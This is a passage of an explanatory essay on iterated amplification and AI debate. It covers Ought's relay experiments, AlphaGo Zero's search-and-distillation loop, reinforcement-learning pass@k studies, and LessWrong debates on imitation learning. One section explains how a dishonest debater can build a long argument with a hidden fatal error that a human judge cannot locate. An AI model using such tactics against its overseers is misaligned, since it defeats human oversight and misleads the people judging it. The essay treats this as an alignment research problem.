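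The results are good evidence that people struggle to pass on half-finished thinking in a few minutes, but weaker evidence about HCH. In a relay, everybody continues the same piece of work, whereas in a tree each person chooses separate questions to delegate. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* lists a sequence of short tasks among the simple schemes that are "definitely not sufficient on their own" for non-trivial problems. Shah also recalled that Ought deliberately tested the hardest cases.

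Experiments on debate revealed a different problem. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them, following one path through a tree of claims instead of reading the whole tree. Beth Barnes and Christiano tested this with people in place of the AI systems. Barnes said on AXRP that the debaters knew a good deal of physics, while the judges, recruited through the online labour marketplace Mechanical Turk, knew little. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They built such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

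The dishonest debater starts with a wrong answer and supports it with a claim that has about an even chance of being true. They support that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. If the chances are independent, the probability that ten such claims are all true is about 1 in 1,000. Both debaters can be almost certain that the argument contains a mistake, but neither knows where it is. A complicated honest argument can look much the same to the judge. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

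They believed this might be an important limitation for iterated amplification as well as debate. They had hoped people could trust an enormous argument after following only small parts of it. They now thought the argument had to be small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. Hobson doubted that a tree could find a proof like that of Fermat's Last Theorem. These experiments suggest that even if it produced an apparent proof, its users might not be able to tell whether it was valid.

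### Tests with language models

Language models have since completed divided tasks on a scale Ought could not attempt with people. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, so one mistake in every thousand moves would have produced more than a thousand errors. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate model calls and counted the answers as votes until one was far enough ahead. The system, which also discarded badly formed replies, completed the puzzle without a mistake.

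This shows that errors don't have to build up over a very long chain of small tasks. But the position of the discs, unlike the notes in Ought's relay, contains everything a helper needs to know about the earlier work. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the models didn't need to work out how to divide the problem.

A closer test came in September 2026, when Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Dividing the work succeeded on Hobson's own example, in a subject with the layers of concepts he was worried about.

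The agents had two advantages over Hobson's median humans and Euclids, though. They had learned a great deal of modern mathematics in training, so none had to learn it within an hour. They also had a proof to work from, which Wiles had found through the theory of elliptic curves, with help from Richard Taylor on the final argument. Turning a published proof into one that a computer can check still means filling in an enormous amount of detail, but the agents did not have to discover that a route to the theorem existed.

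A proof checker also removes several of the difficulties that critics had raised. Once it has confirmed a theorem, other agents can rely on the theorem without following the proof, because the formal statement specifies exactly what it means. This avoids much of the explaining that Byrnes's engineers had to do. The checker also catches hidden mistakes wherever they are, and persuasive messages have no effect on it. The result is therefore strong evidence that a team can divide up a very large proof when its members know the subject and a computer can check their work. It is much weaker evidence for tasks such as economic policy, where no program can check each step and nobody has a finished answer to work from.

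## Whether a trained model can keep what the amplified system can do

Even if a team of helpers outperforms any human, that doesn't answer Rice's third question, which is how a later model escapes the limits of the first. The team's gains carry over only if distillation can fit most of them into one fast model. If distillation loses too much, the next team has helpers no better than the last, and further rounds achieve nothing. Shah hoped that distillation would make the agent faster with little loss of ability.

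### AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence for that hope comes from Go. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October. The system started from random play and learned only from games against itself. The next day, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano described it as a proof of concept for his method.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the program learned. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using *p* to choose which moves to explore and *v* to judge the positions they lead to. The moves it explores most often receive the highest probabilities in a new list, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than *p* does.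 Training then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises *p* for differing from π, and the third keeps the network's weights, θ, small. In Christiano's terms, the search is amplification and training *p* to match π is distillation. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better training target.

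Silver and colleagues trained the program for 40 days, then compared it with its predecessors and with its own network playing without search. They rated playing strength on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of the time.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
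| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Distillation lost a great deal of strength here. If the scale holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. But the network had started from random play, and by the end it was nearly as strong without search as AlphaGo Fan was with search. In Nguyen's terms, the gain *a* was larger than the loss *d*.

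The program still needed its search to play at its best. If iterated amplification worked the same way, its users would have to run the whole team for the hardest questions, which would take far more computation than a single call to the distilled model.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This bears on Rice's question about the robot that watches him, because in Go a network that roughly copied a strong and improving teacher played better than one that copied humans well.

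But Go has an advantage over most questions because every game has a winner under the rules, and z brings that result into every round of training. If the network overrates a bad position, the program loses games from it and *v* falls. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that somebody wins even when both players move at random, so the simulations always provide a signal. A model that answers questions about economic policy gets no such signal from consulting copies of itself. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments, in which X learned without being given the correct answers.

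### When one call is not enough

Evans and colleagues used their multiplication example to show two ways distillation can fail. A small neural network can't learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when it is trained on correct products of numbers up to a million. Iterated amplification would make this harder, because the network would be learning from its own answers, some of which would be wrong. A better model might solve this problem, since long multiplication doesn't take many steps.

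The other failure can happen with any model, because one call to a network performs a fixed amount of computation, while the number of base-case answers passes a trillion after 40 levels of splitting each task in two. Unless the task has a shortcut, no training method can fit the whole tree into that call. Evans and colleagues offered AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, as a partial counterexample. Its network plays imperfectly, but it approximates an exponentially large tree of possible games well enough to be impressive by human standards. They also suggested letting the system choose between answering in one call and falling back on the slower amplified model.

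Distilling one language model into another is much easier. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can use little compute to recover most or all of a model's performance by training a weaker model on its outputs. For abilities learned through reinforcement learning, this takes much less compute than the original training. But the teacher in these cases is already a single model, so there is no tree of calls to compress.

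*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* is a closer test, because its models learned the harder problems only from their own answers. A small model that had learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards, went on to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Multiplication at first went badly. The model started with correct answers to products of five-digit numbers, but after seven rounds it got only 13.7% of six-digit products right, because its mistakes had entered the training data and produced more mistakes.

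The researchers fixed this with two filters. They discarded answers that were suspiciously short, and kept only those on which at least four of five separately trained models agreed. For five-digit by six-digit multiplication, requiring this agreement raised the accuracy of the training answers from 31% to 93.3%. By round 31 the models could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. Agreement between models partly replaced the outside score that Go provides, but it can't catch a mistake that most of the models share. The models wrote out their intermediate steps, so they had not done what Evans and colleagues imagined, which was to compress the calculation into a single call.

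### Copying a person who is still learning

A 2025 dispute on LessWrong concerned a different kind of loss. Cole Wyeth had proposed a scheme related to iterated amplification, which he developed with Abram Demski. A human takes advice from a slightly more intelligent AI, under rules meant to make bad advice harmless. Developers record what the two do together, train a successor to imitate it, and repeat the process with a more intelligent adviser.

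Steven Byrnes objected that the imitation step could capture a snapshot of a person but not how that person figures things out over weeks and months. Language models contain a lot of knowledge that humans already have, but their weights stay fixed while they run. He therefore thought one round of distillation would be a "giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes answered that the same reasoning would apply to AlphaZero, and proposed a test:

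1. Train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop.
2. Train an ordinary neural network on records of how AlphaZero improved from 0 to 2500.
3. Freeze the network's weights and see whether it can continue the improvement by itself to 3500, far beyond any human.

Byrnes was confident that the network would fail. He said it is easy to copy AlphaZero as it is at one moment but hard to copy the process by which it improves. Wyeth agreed at first, but later said that a future imitation learner could succeed if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero had.

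The writer Gwern thought a language model could run such a process itself. It would write out Go positions with an estimate of each one's value, look several moves ahead, correct the estimates and train on the corrections. Byrnes didn't dispute this, but said it supported his point, because something other than imitation was now changing the weights. That could also undermine the safety that imitation was supposed to provide. For example, a model that learns Pac-Man from people who are nice to the ghosts will soon stop being nice to them if it then trains to maximise its score.

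Byrnes developed the argument in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In the discussion he imagined a language model trained on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject. He predicted that it could not build on the ideas in them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a model with fixed weights has to make sense of the whole text again each time it produces a word, whereas a student's brain changes as she studies.

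Another participant replied that the model could write explanations for itself and refer to them later, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes said such notes would just make the textbook longer. Nobody had tested this experimentally.

Byrnes's argument is less damaging to iterated amplification than it first appears, because distillation changes the weights in every round. Another commenter suggested that a model could learn something from a text it was reading, generate training data from it, and use that data to teach a new model. Byrnes answered that any learning would then come from the code that ran this loop, not from imitation, and that such systems were outside the scope of his post. Iterated amplification is a loop of this kind. Once a team has worked out what a matrix is, the next model can learn it during training.

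But if inventing matrices takes one mind months of learning, a team of helpers with fixed weights may never invent them, in which case there will be nothing to distil. Christiano's problem of writing a textbook on relativity without knowing calculus therefore arises for trained models as well as for people.

### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai asked on LessWrong whether this sort of weakness explained why AI companies relied mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and training makes the successful attempts more likely. His impression was that language models, even after training on almost everything humans have written, reason too poorly for iterated amplification to improve them without limit. If so, he wondered whether language models were deficient or human reasoning was. In the second case, HCH was never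 going to work. He also raised the possibility that no reasoner of any kind can become arbitrarily capable just by repeating the process.

One participant thought language models had a fixable deficiency, but that HCH faced a more general limit, which is that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. Collecting more evidence often takes far less computation than reasoning out the answer. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, however long the forecaster thinks. AlphaGo Zero never faced this limit because the rules of Go contain everything there is to know about the game. Mathematics is similar, but economic policy requires evidence about the world.

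The same participant pointed out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also works partly by training a model to solve quickly what it first solved slowly. Another participant agreed, but thought this required a good initial sense of which approaches were worth trying. They thought a model could learn this sense from checkable problems in mathematics and programming, up to human level and somewhat beyond, but not without limit.

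So the two methods have more in common than Dai's question implies. Giving a model 256 attempts at a problem and having a checker pick out a correct answer is a crude form of amplification, in which nobody splits the problem into parts and the checker replaces the human's judgement. Training the model to give that answer on its first attempt is distillation.

### Does the next round start from a higher level?

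Researchers measure such training with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 describes the distilled model and pass@256 describes what the model and a checker can do together, and both have to rise for gains to compound.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, but not the share it solves at least once in many attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share solved within 256 attempts, fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and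 colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

The transfer was also incomplete. With all six training algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 percentage points below the original model's pass@256. One LessWrong reader concluded that the method did no real amplification and could not drive a loop like Christiano's.

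*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a smaller model. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training produced a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

Other LessWrong readers thought that pass@k could hide important gains on long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and a model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to count as a useful ability. If training makes each step reliable, the model can do something new in practice, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

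Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual method stalls. A common version compares each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the spread of the rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and Âᵢ is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it can't quite solve. Cai and colleagues therefore identified problems that a model could barely solve, or not quite solve, in 256 attempts. They gave it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these before resuming reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5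 points.

Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger teacher expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Both results support Shah's claim that better training data matters, and suggest why repeated attempts alone might not be enough. The amplified system has to solve problems that the current model fails at every time. In these experiments the developers used an outside teacher, whereas in iterated amplification the human and copies of the model have to do the teaching.

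A trained model may be able to keep what the amplified system can do if it can combine what it already knows. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers trained models on problems made by joining two others, then tested them on problems made from three. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was about 40% after training on the original problems and 69% after training on the joined ones. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 78%.

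In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model has to combine several given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and new ways of arranging the calculation. They learned calculations that split into roughly equal parts earlier than long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided arrangements remained difficult. These lopsided calculations are a mild form of the uneven splitting that Rice feared in his notes.

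AI systems have since settled mathematical problems that people had failed to resolve for decades, so trained models have surpassed the best human work in at least one field. Laboratories have made little public about how they trained these models, so outsiders can't tell how closely the process resembled iterated amplification. However, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid without relying on the judgement of the model or its teacher, just as the rules of Go determine who won a game.
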